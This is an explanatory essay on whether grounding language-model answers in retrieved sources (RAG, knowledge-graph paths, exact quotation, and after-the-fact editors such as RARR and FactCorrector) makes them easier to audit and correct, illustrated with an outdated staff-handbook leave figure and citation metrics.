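# Does grounding a language model's answers in chosen sources make them easier to audit and correct?

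## How models are given sources, and what auditing and correcting an answer involve

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When it is given only a question, any facts in its answer come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called these parameters the model's parametric memory. Grounding means giving the model selected external text or facts, on which it bases its answer. This lets the model answer from private or recent documents that it never saw in training. It is also meant to let a reader check the answer against the text and correct any errors.

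Language models store a great deal of information in their parameters but recall it unevenly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when the prompt contained the article text leading up to them. When the models had to answer questions that varied in wording and direction, without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts.

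The larger difficulty for an auditor is that an answer from parametric memory has no record of its source. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. They checked a sample of atomic claims, statements small enough to judge supported or unsupported on their own, against Wikipedia and selected web sources. In a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were true, and the evidence refuted only about 1%. The checkers could not tell whether the remaining 30.5% were obscure knowledge or plausible invention, because the evidence neither supported nor refuted them.

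### From a collection of documents to a cited answer

The usual way to ground a model is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection, called the corpus, for relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt before generating the answer. Suppose a company builds such a system to answer employees' questions about the staff handbook. The handbook's leave page lists 20 days of annual leave for full-time staff, but the company raised the allowance to 25 days in January and nobody updated the page.

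Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the corpus into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used the same length for their benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, partly because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page. But Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that cutting at a fixed length can split a thought between two passages. In the handbook, "20 days" could land in one passage and "for full-time staff only" in the next.

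When a question arrives, the system searches its sources for relevant passages. Sparse search matches words, so it works well for names and product codes but handles paraphrase poorly. Dense search uses a neural network to turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how well its list matches the question's. It can match a question about "holiday" to a page that uses only the term "annual leave". In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of choosing passage z for question x is proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the lists for the passage and the question, and the dot denotes their inner product. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

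The system has to choose among the passages the search returns. A second model often reorders them and drops the weak ones, because models make poorer use of a prompt as it gets longer. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text on building such systems, recommends that each selected passage keep its source, web address and date. Keeping these details takes little effort and helps an auditor. If the leave page is dated two years ago, for example, the auditor has reason to check whether its figure still holds.

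Next the system writes the passages into the prompt. Gao, Yen and colleagues began the prompt with two finished examples to show the model what to produce. The instruction to answer accurately and concisely comes next, followed by the retrieved passages with numbers and titles, and then the question. The model then writes its answer and puts passage numbers after each sentence. These citations are an addition to standard RAG, which, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, uses retrieved documents without citing them.

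Commercial versions can locate the cited text more precisely. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature that splits supplied documents into sentences and returns the exact text cited for a claim, along with its position. The position is a character range for plain text and a page range for a PDF. A reader of the handbook answer would see the sentence about 20 days itself.

In these pipelines, the designer fixes the sequence of steps. Tang and colleagues contrast them with agentic systems, in which the model chooses as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The steps then vary by question, so an auditor needs a log of them. Even a log of searches does not establish that the answer came from them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that some agents with their search tools switched off could still answer many questions from benchmarks meant to test searching.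 One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 20.4 without tools and 49.4 points higher with search.

### When the citations are added

Systems that show citations produce them at different stages, and readers can seldom tell the order from the finished page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangements.

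A system can let the model answer from parametric memory and look for supporting sources afterwards. Attaching citations to the finished text is called post-hoc citation. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) did this by joining the question and answer into a single search query, then citing the highest-scoring passage that contained the answer. In post-hoc correction, the system also changes the text. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) had a model write questions about each point in a finished answer, searched the web for evidence on each, and edited the answer wherever the evidence disagreed.

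Citations can also be post-hoc in a system that looks like ordinary RAG from the outside. The system retrieves passages and puts them in the model's prompt, but after the model answers, it runs a separate search to attach citations. Because the second search is independent of the first, the passage a reader clicks on may never have been in the prompt.

In the third arrangement, generation-time citation, the system first retrieves sources, and the model then writes the answer and its citations together, as in the numbered layout above.

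Researchers have mostly studied systems that retrieve sources before writing an answer. Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 134 papers, of which 126 used external sources. Of those, 58% retrieved sources before generation, 18% after it and 4% during it. In the other 20%, the user supplied the text, so the system did not search. The review counts papers up to February 2025, so it does not show which methods companies use now.

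### What an auditor has to ask

Suppose an employee asks about leave and the system replies "Full-time staff get 20 days", citing the leave page. Auditing that reply means asking three separate questions.

The source supports the claim because the page gives the same number. This property is citation support, which many papers call citation correctness.

It is harder to tell whether the model used the source. Twenty days is a common allowance, so the model might have written that figure without being given the page. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model did use the source, and researchers disagree about how much citation faithfulness matters to someone checking an answer.

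Is the source right? No. The allowance is 25 days.

Most measurement concerns support, and most of it descends from a definition by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies some part P of a corpus along with the statement s, and a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". (*RARR* has the same test with other letters: "According to A, y", where A is the set of evidence and y is the text under examination.)

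Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a hearer can work it out from the dates, so the claim passes. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested as it stands, because nobody can tell who "he" is or when he was 25, so the judge must first fill in the meaning from the conversation. The definition also fixes a time, since a sentence such as "Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when someone says it.

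To apply the test, Bohnet and colleagues asked human raters whether they could interpret everything in the answer and whether the source fully supported it. An answer counts as attributable if most raters say yes to both.

The test doesn't measure whether the statement is true. "According to the handbook, full-time staff get 20 days" was correct before January and is still correct now. Rashkin and colleagues left truth out on purpose, treating the source as a given reference and leaving its quality to a separate evaluation. This is practical because two people can settle whether a paragraph supports a sentence by reading both, whereas settling whether the sentence is true may take knowledge that neither has. Bohnet and colleagues add that a visible source lets readers judge its trustworthiness for themselves. But if nobody at the company is responsible for checking the handbook, answers can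 score perfectly on attribution and still give every employee the wrong number.

### Having a model apply the test

Human judgment is slow and expensive, so researchers use an entailment model to test whether a source supports a statement. The model estimates whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a citation, the system enters the cited passage as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as a support score. With the leave page as the premise, "Full-time staff get 20 days" should score high and "Full-time staff get 25 days" should score low. Those scores would correctly reflect what the page says, even though the page is wrong about how much leave staff get.

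Honovich and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, compared 12 automatic methods on texts that people had already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. Their entailment model averaged 81.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. Accuracy fell when the source was longer than about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The methods also missed some small errors. For example, all the best methods misjudged a text that called "philately" a French word when its source described it as the English version of a French word.

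General-purpose language models now often do this judging, but the problem remains. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model and human researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model found full support and the researcher did not. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Without that system, agreement rose to 75% and 81%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues against polling several judges, because their thresholds are idiosyncratic and a majority vote still provides no correct answer to check against. A set of reference labels does provide one. Without such labels, an automatic support score is best treated as an estimate that is probably too high.

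### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two scores based on judgments of individual statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Every statement about the outside world counts towards recall, however obvious it seems. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

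Here is a longer answer from the handbook system, with five statements.

| Statement | Page cited | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff get 20 days of annual leave. | Leave | Yes |
| Staff book leave through the staff portal. | Booking | Yes |
| Bookings need two weeks' notice. | Booking | Yes |
| Staff can carry ten unused days into the next year. | Leave | No, the page says five |
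| Public holidays come on top of the allowance. | None | No page to check |

Three of the five statements are fully supported by their citations, so citation recall is 3/5. Three of the four citations support their statements, so citation precision is 3/4. The uncited sentence about public holidays lowers recall but does not affect precision. If a system instead cited every page of the handbook after every sentence, its recall would rise, but its precision would fall sharply and a reader would be no better off.

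Scoring citations is harder when a sentence has several. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence on two benefits of cycling, where one source covers heart health and another covers cholesterol. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count towards precision. Gao, Yen and colleagues automated a similar rule. For recall, they join all the passages cited for a statement and test whether the combined text supports it. For precision, they mark a citation as irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone but the other citations together do. If the combined text does not support the statement, none of its citations counts towards precision.

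In the table, the sentence about 20 days scores full marks on both measures, even though someone who relied on it would lose a week's holiday. The sentence about public holidays may well be true but scores zero.

### What correcting an answer can mean

When someone at the company notices the wrong allowance, the quickest remedy is to change 20 to 25 in that answer and tell the person who asked. Post-hoc correction automates this kind of repair, but it can only be as accurate as the evidence it uses. If the model had answered from parametric memory and happened to write 25, a system that checked the answer against the old leave page would have changed the correct figure to 20.

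The company can also fix the source, here by editing one line of the leave page. Lewis and colleagues saw this as a main attraction of RAG, because people can inspect and directly revise an external store of text, while a model cannot easily revise the knowledge stored in its parameters.

Stopping the error from recurring takes more than updating the page. The system searches an index built from the old text, so someone has to rebuild the index. A leaflet for new starters may also give the old figure of 20 days, and the search may retrieve that leaflet next time. Even with the new page in its prompt, the model could still write an allowance familiar from its training data instead of 25.

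## The case for supplying sources before the answer is written

Supporters of supplying sources first would start with the leave page, because it is the part of the system that a person can read and edit. In their position paper *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued that models which retrieve text should replace purely parametric models as the next generation of language models.

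Asai and colleagues listed five weaknesses in a model that stores all its knowledge in parameters. It makes factual errors, especially about subjects that seldom come up in its training data. People struggle to verify its answers. Nobody can easily remove a particular text from it, such as for privacy or copyright reasons. Updating it takes a lot of computation, and it has to be very large to store enough knowledge. They thought retrieval would help with all five, but for an auditor the case rests mainly on verification and updating.

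### What people can do with a separate set of passages

Asai and colleagues write a parametric model as y = f_θ(x), where x is the question, y is the answer and θ stands for the parameters. If a retrieval system first finds some text z, the answer becomes y = f_θ(x, z). They expect z to "help practitioners inspect the correctness of model outputs", and most of their argument is about what people can do once z exists as separate, readable text.

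The retrieved text, z, is short, and the system has it before the model writes anything. The model sees only the passages that the search selected, even when the corpus is enormous. Most systems in Asai and colleagues' survey searched on the order of a billion tokens, and two searched more than a trillion. A handbook system might put three pages in the prompt and save a copy, so an employee who doubts the answer needs to read only those three pages.

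Saving the source pages z limits how much a checker has to read. Someone checking a claim from parametric memory may have to search everything ever published, and finding no support proves little, as with the unresolved claims in *LLMPEDIA*. With z saved, the checker only has to decide whether those pages support the claim, and finding that they don't is a useful result. The alternative is to look for sources after the answer is written, but Asai and colleagues called after-the-fact attribution and fact-checking "challenging and largely unsolved tasks". They cited two 2023 papers that found attributions more accurate when the model had its evidence while writing.

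The saved passages also help to locate the cause of an error. If the leave page in z has the wrong number, someone in human resources has to correct the page. If the right page exists but is missing from z, the search failed. If z has the right figure and the answer has a different one, the model misread the page or ignored it. A wrong answer from parametric memory can't be traced this way, because θ is billions of numbers that nobody can read like a page.

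Supplying sources can also make answers easier to correct. Lewis and colleagues argued that text is easier to revise than a model's parameters, and they replaced an entire search index without retraining their model. Asai and colleagues add that further training can make a model lose knowledge it had before.

Researchers were still making this point in 2026, in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* and *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*. The system in *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) compresses much of its knowledge into trained modules for speed, but keeps a separate store of written facts for updates.

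If grounding lets people find and remove the cause of a wrong answer, it is useful even when it doesn't make answers more accurate.

### A path through a graph of facts

One way to make z easy to inspect is to store it as a knowledge graph, which holds facts as triples such as (Canberra, capital of, Australia). In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) had a model search such a graph step by step and keep the paths it followed.

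In their worked example, the question is which party holds the majority in the country where Canberra lies. The model picks out the entity Canberra, and a program fetches every relation attached to it. The model keeps the three most promising: "capital of", "country" and "territory". The program then fetches the entities these lead to, and the model keeps the best, Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The model then evaluates whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it starts another round from the new entities. With three paths and up to three rounds, a question takes at most 22 calls to the model.

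The graph in this example had no "majority party" relation. The search reached (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model supplied Albanese's party from memory. The answer was right, but the path an auditor would see doesn't include his party.

Sun and colleagues examined the correct answers on three sets of questions and found that roughly 20% rested on the model's memory alone, while about another 7% combined memory with the graph. Some of this is by design, since the method has the model answer from memory when three rounds of search find too little. They also found that in 21% of correct answers, on average, the path shared nothing with the reference path. They took this as a sign that the method discovers new paths through the graph, though some of those answers may have come from memory.

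The method made models of the time more accurate. On one question set, GPT-4 answered 67.3% of questions correctly when it reasoned step by step without the graph, and 82.6% with the graph.

Sun and colleagues also wanted people to use the paths to correct the graph. In their example, the system was asked where the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic holds its spring training. It answered "Bright House Field", following a path from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies and from the team to its stadium. The link between mascot and team was right, but the triple (Philadelphia Phillies, Arena Stadium, Bright House Field) was out of date because the stadium was renamed Spectrum Field in 2017. A user who sees the old triple in the path can ask the model to correct it and then ask the question again.

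The case fits the argument well because the search had found the relevant fact and the model had read it properly. The fault lay in the source, so correcting one triple could fix every later answer that depends on it. But this is one example, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often tracing a path leads to the faulty triple or how often the replacement is right.

Someone also had to suspect the answer was wrong and find the new name in some source. The stadium had become BayCare Ballpark in February 2021, about two years before the paper, so changing "Bright House Field" to "Spectrum Field" would have replaced one outdated name with another. A visible path can direct a person to the fact that needs checking, but they still need a current source to check it against.

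### Writing out the knowledge before the reply

Some of the information in a staff handbook doesn't fit into triples. *Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to ordinary sentences by splitting a chatbot into two parts. In the main experiment, a knowledge model reads the conversation, searches Wikipedia and writes a sentence containing the relevant fact. A response model then uses the conversation and that sentence to write the reply. Anyone who doubts the reply can look at the sentence the response model was given.

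People can also change the knowledge a reply is based on. In a chat about huskies, the knowledge model wrote a sentence about sled dog racing, and the reply was about racing too. The researchers then replaced that sentence with an invented one saying that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The new reply described huskies as delivery dogs for companies like Starbucks. For a question about when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game, the reply gave 2014, the year from the knowledge model. When the researchers replaced the year with "good chance next week", the reply gave that instead.

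That suggests correcting a source may correct the answer, but it also means that the response model will repeat a false sentence as readily as a true one. The researchers chose which examples to show, so these may not be typical.

In Adolphs and colleagues' tests on a set of real Google queries, the reply contained the knowledge model's answer only 76% of the time. They raised this to 96.8% by generating more candidate replies and picking one that included the answer, but only 46.3% of the replies contained the correct answer. When they supplied the correct answer themselves, 95.5% of the replies contained it. Nearly all the remaining errors therefore came from finding the fact rather than writing the reply. This would have been hard to learn from a system that did both jobs at once.

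Experts read 100 replies from each system and found invented or mistaken facts in 7% of one system's replies, against 16% of a standard RAG chatbot's. They rated 53% of the first system's replies as engaging, against 66% of the chatbot's. Most of the models had about 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about current systems from these percentages.

Whatever the model's size, the knowledge sentence is in the model's own words, so an auditor still has to compare it with the Wikipedia passage behind it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) dealt with this weakness in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* by requiring exact quotation. Their system, GopherCite, sent each question to Google Search, read the pages that came back and gave an answer with a passage copied from one of them. While the model was writing the quotation,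 the software allowed only text that occurred in the source, so the model couldn't invent a quotation.

Human raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to short factual questions, and 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation, to be both plausible and supported by the quotation. When the system could decline to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

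GopherCite read its sources before answering, but it wrote the quotation after the answer. With c for the retrieved documents, the researchers put it this way:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

In Menick and colleagues' method, the model generates an answer from the question and the documents, then selects evidence based on that answer. They acknowledge that the method does not try to guarantee that the quotation describes why the model answered as it did. Some later designs select the quotations first.

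Menick and colleagues also found a large gap between support and truth in GopherCite's answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. There was nothing wrong with the page. Menick and colleagues partly blame the task, because if no page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, there is nothing to quote in support of a true answer. Similarly, supporting the claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require listing every president's occupation. Some true claims will therefore fail a check against any short set of passages.

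### Letting the model repair its own graph

In the stadium example, correction starts when somebody notices a mistake. In *TRAIL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model changes the graph while it answers questions. When a search reaches a dead end, the model generates several candidate facts, and a second model combines them. A separate evaluator model scores each resulting fact from 0 to 100, and the system adds those above a threshold to the graph. If a later search reaches an added fact, the evaluator scores it again, and the system deletes it if its updated score is too low.

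TRAIL gives facts in the original graph a fixed score of 100 and rescores only what it has added, so it can correct its own guesses but not errors in its sources. If the Bright House Field triple had been in the graph from the start, it would have stayed there.

Those guesses also make the graph harder to audit. One model generates them from its parametric memory, and they are added once another model approves them, so a later answer can rely on a stored fact that no document supports. The score doesn't reliably distinguish these facts from original ones. In the paper's illustration, a generated triple linking beta-carotene to vitamin A scores 100, the same as an original fact.

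Zhao and colleagues tested accuracy, but not auditing, on five sets of medical and biology questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly on its own, with Think-on-Graph, and with TRAIL.

| Question set | Model alone | With Think-on-Graph | With TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| MedMCQA | 72.0 | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| PubMedQA | 82.2 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
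| MMLU-Pro Health | 72.6 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| MMLU-Pro Biology | 84.8 | 83.8 | 88.7 |

Searching the graph with Think-on-Graph made the model slightly less accurate on four of the five sets. TRAIL gained about four points on two sets and less than half a point on the others. The researchers had deliberately built an incomplete graph, from 30,000 of about 40,600 records, so a more complete one might have helped more. Still, when a capable model has only an incomplete graph to search, accuracy is a weak reason to make it search before answering, and the main reason would have to be the record that the search leaves.

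Other systems use documents to make repairs. The one in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) builds its graph from retrieved text and revises it in every round of research. A check of 6,014 triples from the first round found that 2.4% were faulty. In most of these, the text was related to the fact but did not directly state it, while 0.65% of all the triples had no basis in the text and 0.27% distorted its meaning. This rate is low, but the errors arise between the document and the graph, so an auditor who checks only the source, the search and the model's reading could miss them.

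Researchers haven't settled when a repair needs documents. *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025) considers having models check recorded facts against their own knowledge, and reports that the effect of the prompt's setup varied from model to model. In *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026), the repairing model can query a second agent that searches an outside corpus. The researchers trained a router to predict, for each group of related errors, whether that access will improve the repair.

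Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *KG-TRACES*, addressed the mixing of memory and sources. They trained a model to label each step of its reasoning as either taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. The Canberra path has no such labels. However, the model generates these labels too. A larger model wrote the training examples after seeing the correct answers. People who checked 150 of them judged the reasoning logically sound and factually correct in 86% of the examples from one question set and 83% from the other, but a sound step can still have the wrong label.

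### What the argument assumes

Parts of the case follow from how these systems are built, while the rest needs evidence. By design, a system that logs its prompts has a record of the sources the model was given, and editing a source document doesn't change the model's parameters.

The argument assumes that z contains the information needed to answer the question. Asai and colleagues conceded that search systems mostly rank text by similar wording or meaning, which may not pick out the text that would help. They also left open how to choose and filter the documents in a corpus. When z lacks that information, the model may fill the gap from memory, as it did with Albanese's party.

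It also assumes that the model takes its facts from z. But y = f_θ(x, z) still depends on the parameters θ, and nothing in the formula makes the model prefer the passages to what it learned in training. Asai and colleagues acknowledged that models given retrieved text still write unsupported statements, get distracted by irrelevant passages and overlook large parts of a long prompt. An answer from memory may happen to agree with the passages, as with the 20 days of leave, and editing the passages may then leave the answer unchanged. The direct test is to alter z and see whether y changes to match, across many questions and with current models.

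An error was easy to locate in the stadium case because the path contained only two facts. An agent that runs dozens of searches leaves a much longer record, and whether people can find the faulty step in it is an empirical question.

Someone also has to compare each answer with its quotation. Menick and colleagues paid raters to do this, but an employee checking an answer before booking a holiday isn't paid to make that comparison.

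Even if all of this held, it would show that supplying sources first helps, not that it works better than checking afterwards. For that comparison, Asai and colleagues relied on 2023 findings about the accuracy of attributions. Those findings don't measure how easily a person can find and fix an error.

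## The case for checking and revising the answer afterwards

The rival view is that the model should write its answer first and the system should look for evidence afterwards. The system can then search for evidence on a specific claim, such as "Full-time staff get 20 days", whereas a handbook system that retrieves first has to predict from the question which pages will matter.

Researchers still compare new systems of this kind with RARR, which Gao and colleagues built in 2022. RARR needs only the text, so it works on any model's output, including that of a commercial model its users can't retrain. Gao and colleagues also designed it to keep the wording and structure of the original. They doubted that giving a model documents before it answers was enough, since models don't always stick to them.

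Writing first also gives the model more freedom. Huang (2026) describes a trade-off in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A system that must select supporting passages before it writes each sentence may miss one and so leave a valid fact out of the answer. A system that writes first avoids this, but has more work to do later tracing each claim back to evidence.

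### How RARR checks a passage

Gao and colleagues used worked examples to show the model what to do. One is a short passage about the nasal cycle. According to the passage, the nose switches between nostrils, about every 45 minutes during sleep, to prevent a build-up of mucus.

RARR begins by having a language model write questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking. In this example, the questions include "How often do your nostrils switch?" and "What is nasal cycle?" The system runs this step three times and pools the questions, because a single run may miss something.

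The system then searches Google for each question. It takes five web pages, cuts them into four-sentence snippets, and keeps the snippet that a separate model scores as most relevant to the question.

Next, the model checks for agreement by writing down the answers that the passage and the snippet each imply and deciding whether they match. For the question about timing, the passage implies 45 minutes, but the snippet gives an average of about two hours, from a small 2016 study, so the two disagree.

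The system edits the passage only at this point. The model first identifies the incorrect words and then rewrites the passage, which now reads "about every 2 hours" and is otherwise unchanged. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the original text. It then moves on to the next question, using the revised passage.

At the end, RARR compiles an attribution report of up to five snippets for the reader. It picks the set A that best covers the questions q₁ to q_N, by maximizing

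Cover(A) = Σᵢ max over e in A of S(qᵢ, e),

where S is the relevance score between a question and a snippet e.

Strictly, the evidence in the nose example doesn't support the corrected sentence either. That sentence is about sleep, but the snippet gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep.

Turning the passage into questions helps avoid bias in the search. One of the test passages claimed that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence turned up an article repeating the claim. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article, which reported that South Carolina had overtaken California.

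### Why a revision needs two scores

Gao and colleagues scored each revision on attribution and preservation. Let x be the original text, y the revised text and A the attribution report. Human raters give each sentence s of y a score AIS(s, A), which is 1 if the report fully supports the sentence and 0 if not. The attribution score is the average:

Attr(y, A) = average over s in y of AIS(s, A)

An automatic version replaces the raters with an entailment model and takes the best snippet for each sentence:

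Attr_auto(y, A) = average over s in y of max over e in A of NLI(e, s),

where NLI(e, s) is the probability that snippet e entails sentence s.

Attribution alone is easy to game. A system could delete the answer and paste in any web page it had retrieved, and the score would be perfect, because a page always supports itself. The second score therefore measures how much of the original survives:

Pres_Lev(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

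Lev(x, y) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into y. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven of these edits, so in a passage of 170 characters, preservation is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96. A small edit can still reverse the meaning of a sentence, so raters also judge whether the revision fully keeps the original intent, and preservation is set to zero if it doesn't. Preservation isn't useful on its own either, since a system that never edits anything scores 1.

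The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages, with both given the same evidence. Each row covers 150 passages. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, which is low if either is low.

| Text revised | Editor | Attribution before and after (%) | Intent fully kept (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
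| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 57.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 45.9 |
| Replies in a conversation | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 31.9 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 41.5 |

EFEC raised attribution more than RARR did, but often by deleting content. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC cut this to a single sentence about 2014. RARR corrected only the error, changing 2016 to 2015.

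Even after RARR's revisions, more than half of the sentences in every row still lacked full support. One reason is that RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these are too obvious to need a source, but others are inventions that it should have removed. A reader who sees an attribution report under the text could easily assume that it covers everything, so Gao and colleagues recommended marking the unsupported parts.

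RARR did worse on other kinds of text. On news summaries, the automatic attribution score fell slightly, from 18.3 to 16.9. Many of the summaries were about little-known people, and a search for such a person may return pages about someone else with the same name.

### Later editors

RARR's editor, the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, took about 40 seconds per statement. In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller editor that took about two seconds.

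To train PURR, a small editor, the researchers needed examples of errors paired with corrections. They had GPT-3.5 summarize web evidence on about 6,000 questions into accurate statements, then corrupt them. In one statement, it changed "head coach" to "assistant coach" and 23 years of experience to 19. PURR learned to recover the accurate statement from the corrupted one and the evidence. The training set cost about $250. On automatic versions of the scores above, PURR scored higher than RARR on all three kinds of text, with 72.2 against 67.2 on factual answers.

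The researchers also examined 20 edited passages whose attribution stayed low. In 45% of them, the search had missed the best evidence, and in 35%, the questions did not cover part of the passage. Editing errors accounted for only 5%. Checking an answer afterwards therefore depends on search, just as RAG does.

That 5% is a single case, but a worrying one. The passage credited James Marion Sims, a nineteenth-century American surgeon, with the first caesarean section, in 1846. According to the evidence, the first documented caesarean on a living woman was in 1610. The editor changed the year to 1610 and the country to the UK but kept Sims as the surgeon. This made the passage absurd, yet its attribution score rose from 0.00 to 0.20.

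A more recent system, *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), handles conflicting evidence more carefully. It splits an answer into atomic claims and searches Google for each. A model judges which passages support or contradict each claim, and how the passages relate to one another. The system uses these judgments to calculate the probability that each claim is true. It marks a claim false if the probability is below 0.5 and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. A language model then corrects the false claims and removes the unverified ones. The system keeps the revision only if it has a larger share of supported claims than the original answer.

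On 200 explanatory answers, that share rose from 78% to 97% when Llama 3.3 ran the system and from 62% to 84% when gpt-oss-120b did. These gains probably overstate the method's benefit, because the component that finds the errors also grades the corrections. The starting figures also call for caution, because the two models judged the same answers and their results differed by 16 percentage points.

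The results were more mixed when people reviewed 30 of the corrected answers. FactCorrector had fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The average answer had 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the system fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 correct claims.

Some models are poor at revising text that involves numbers. In *FRED*, a 2025 paper on financial text, GPT-4.1 mini corrected general passages well but barely improved those that required numerical reasoning.

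### Checking an answer that was grounded from the start

A RAG system can both supply sources before the model answers and check the answer against them afterwards.

The later check has to be selective, because most of a grounded answer is usually right. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) sorts each atomic claim into true, false or not mentioned by the retrieved documents, and corrects only the false ones. In a test on biographies written by Llama 2, a small model of the time, 90.2% of the facts had support when the model used RAG. That share fell to 81.4% when the model then rewrote every claim, but was 90.7% when it corrected only the claims it had marked false.

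RARR lowered the score of GPT-3.5's grounded biographies from 93.4 to 85.5, while RAC raised it to 93.7. A later check adds little to an answer that is already good, and a poor check can undo the benefit of grounding.

RAC uses the same documents for writing and checking, so it can catch a misreading but not a bad source such as the outdated leave page.

Sometimes a model gets a fact right but cites the wrong source for it. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025, *CiteFix*) found this while building a RAG product at Amazon. When the page their baseline model cited didn't support its statement, another page in the prompt did about 80% of the time.

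CiteFix leaves the wording alone and reassigns the citations. It splits the answer at its citation marks and compares each piece with every retrieved document. If the model gave a piece two citations, CiteFix replaces them with the two best matches. One version scores the match between piece xᵢ and document dⱼ, for a user's question q, as

f(xᵢ, dⱼ) = 0.8 × (words they share) + 0.2 × (relevance of dⱼ to q).

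This simple formula took about 0.015 seconds per piece. On 50 questions, human auditors passed 15.5% more answers as relevant, complete and properly supported than with the baseline. A trained matching model did about as well, at 15.8%, but took 0.389 seconds per piece.

The best method varied by model. One newer model already cited well, and the simple formula made its citations worse. CiteFix also gives every piece as many citations as it had before, so an invented fact still gets a citation to the document it most resembles.

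*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that searches the literature to check citations in scientific writing. The agent picked the same paper as the human author 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. Agents can also cite web pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this error separately from citing a real page that doesn't support the claim. Checking for missing pages requires opening each link.

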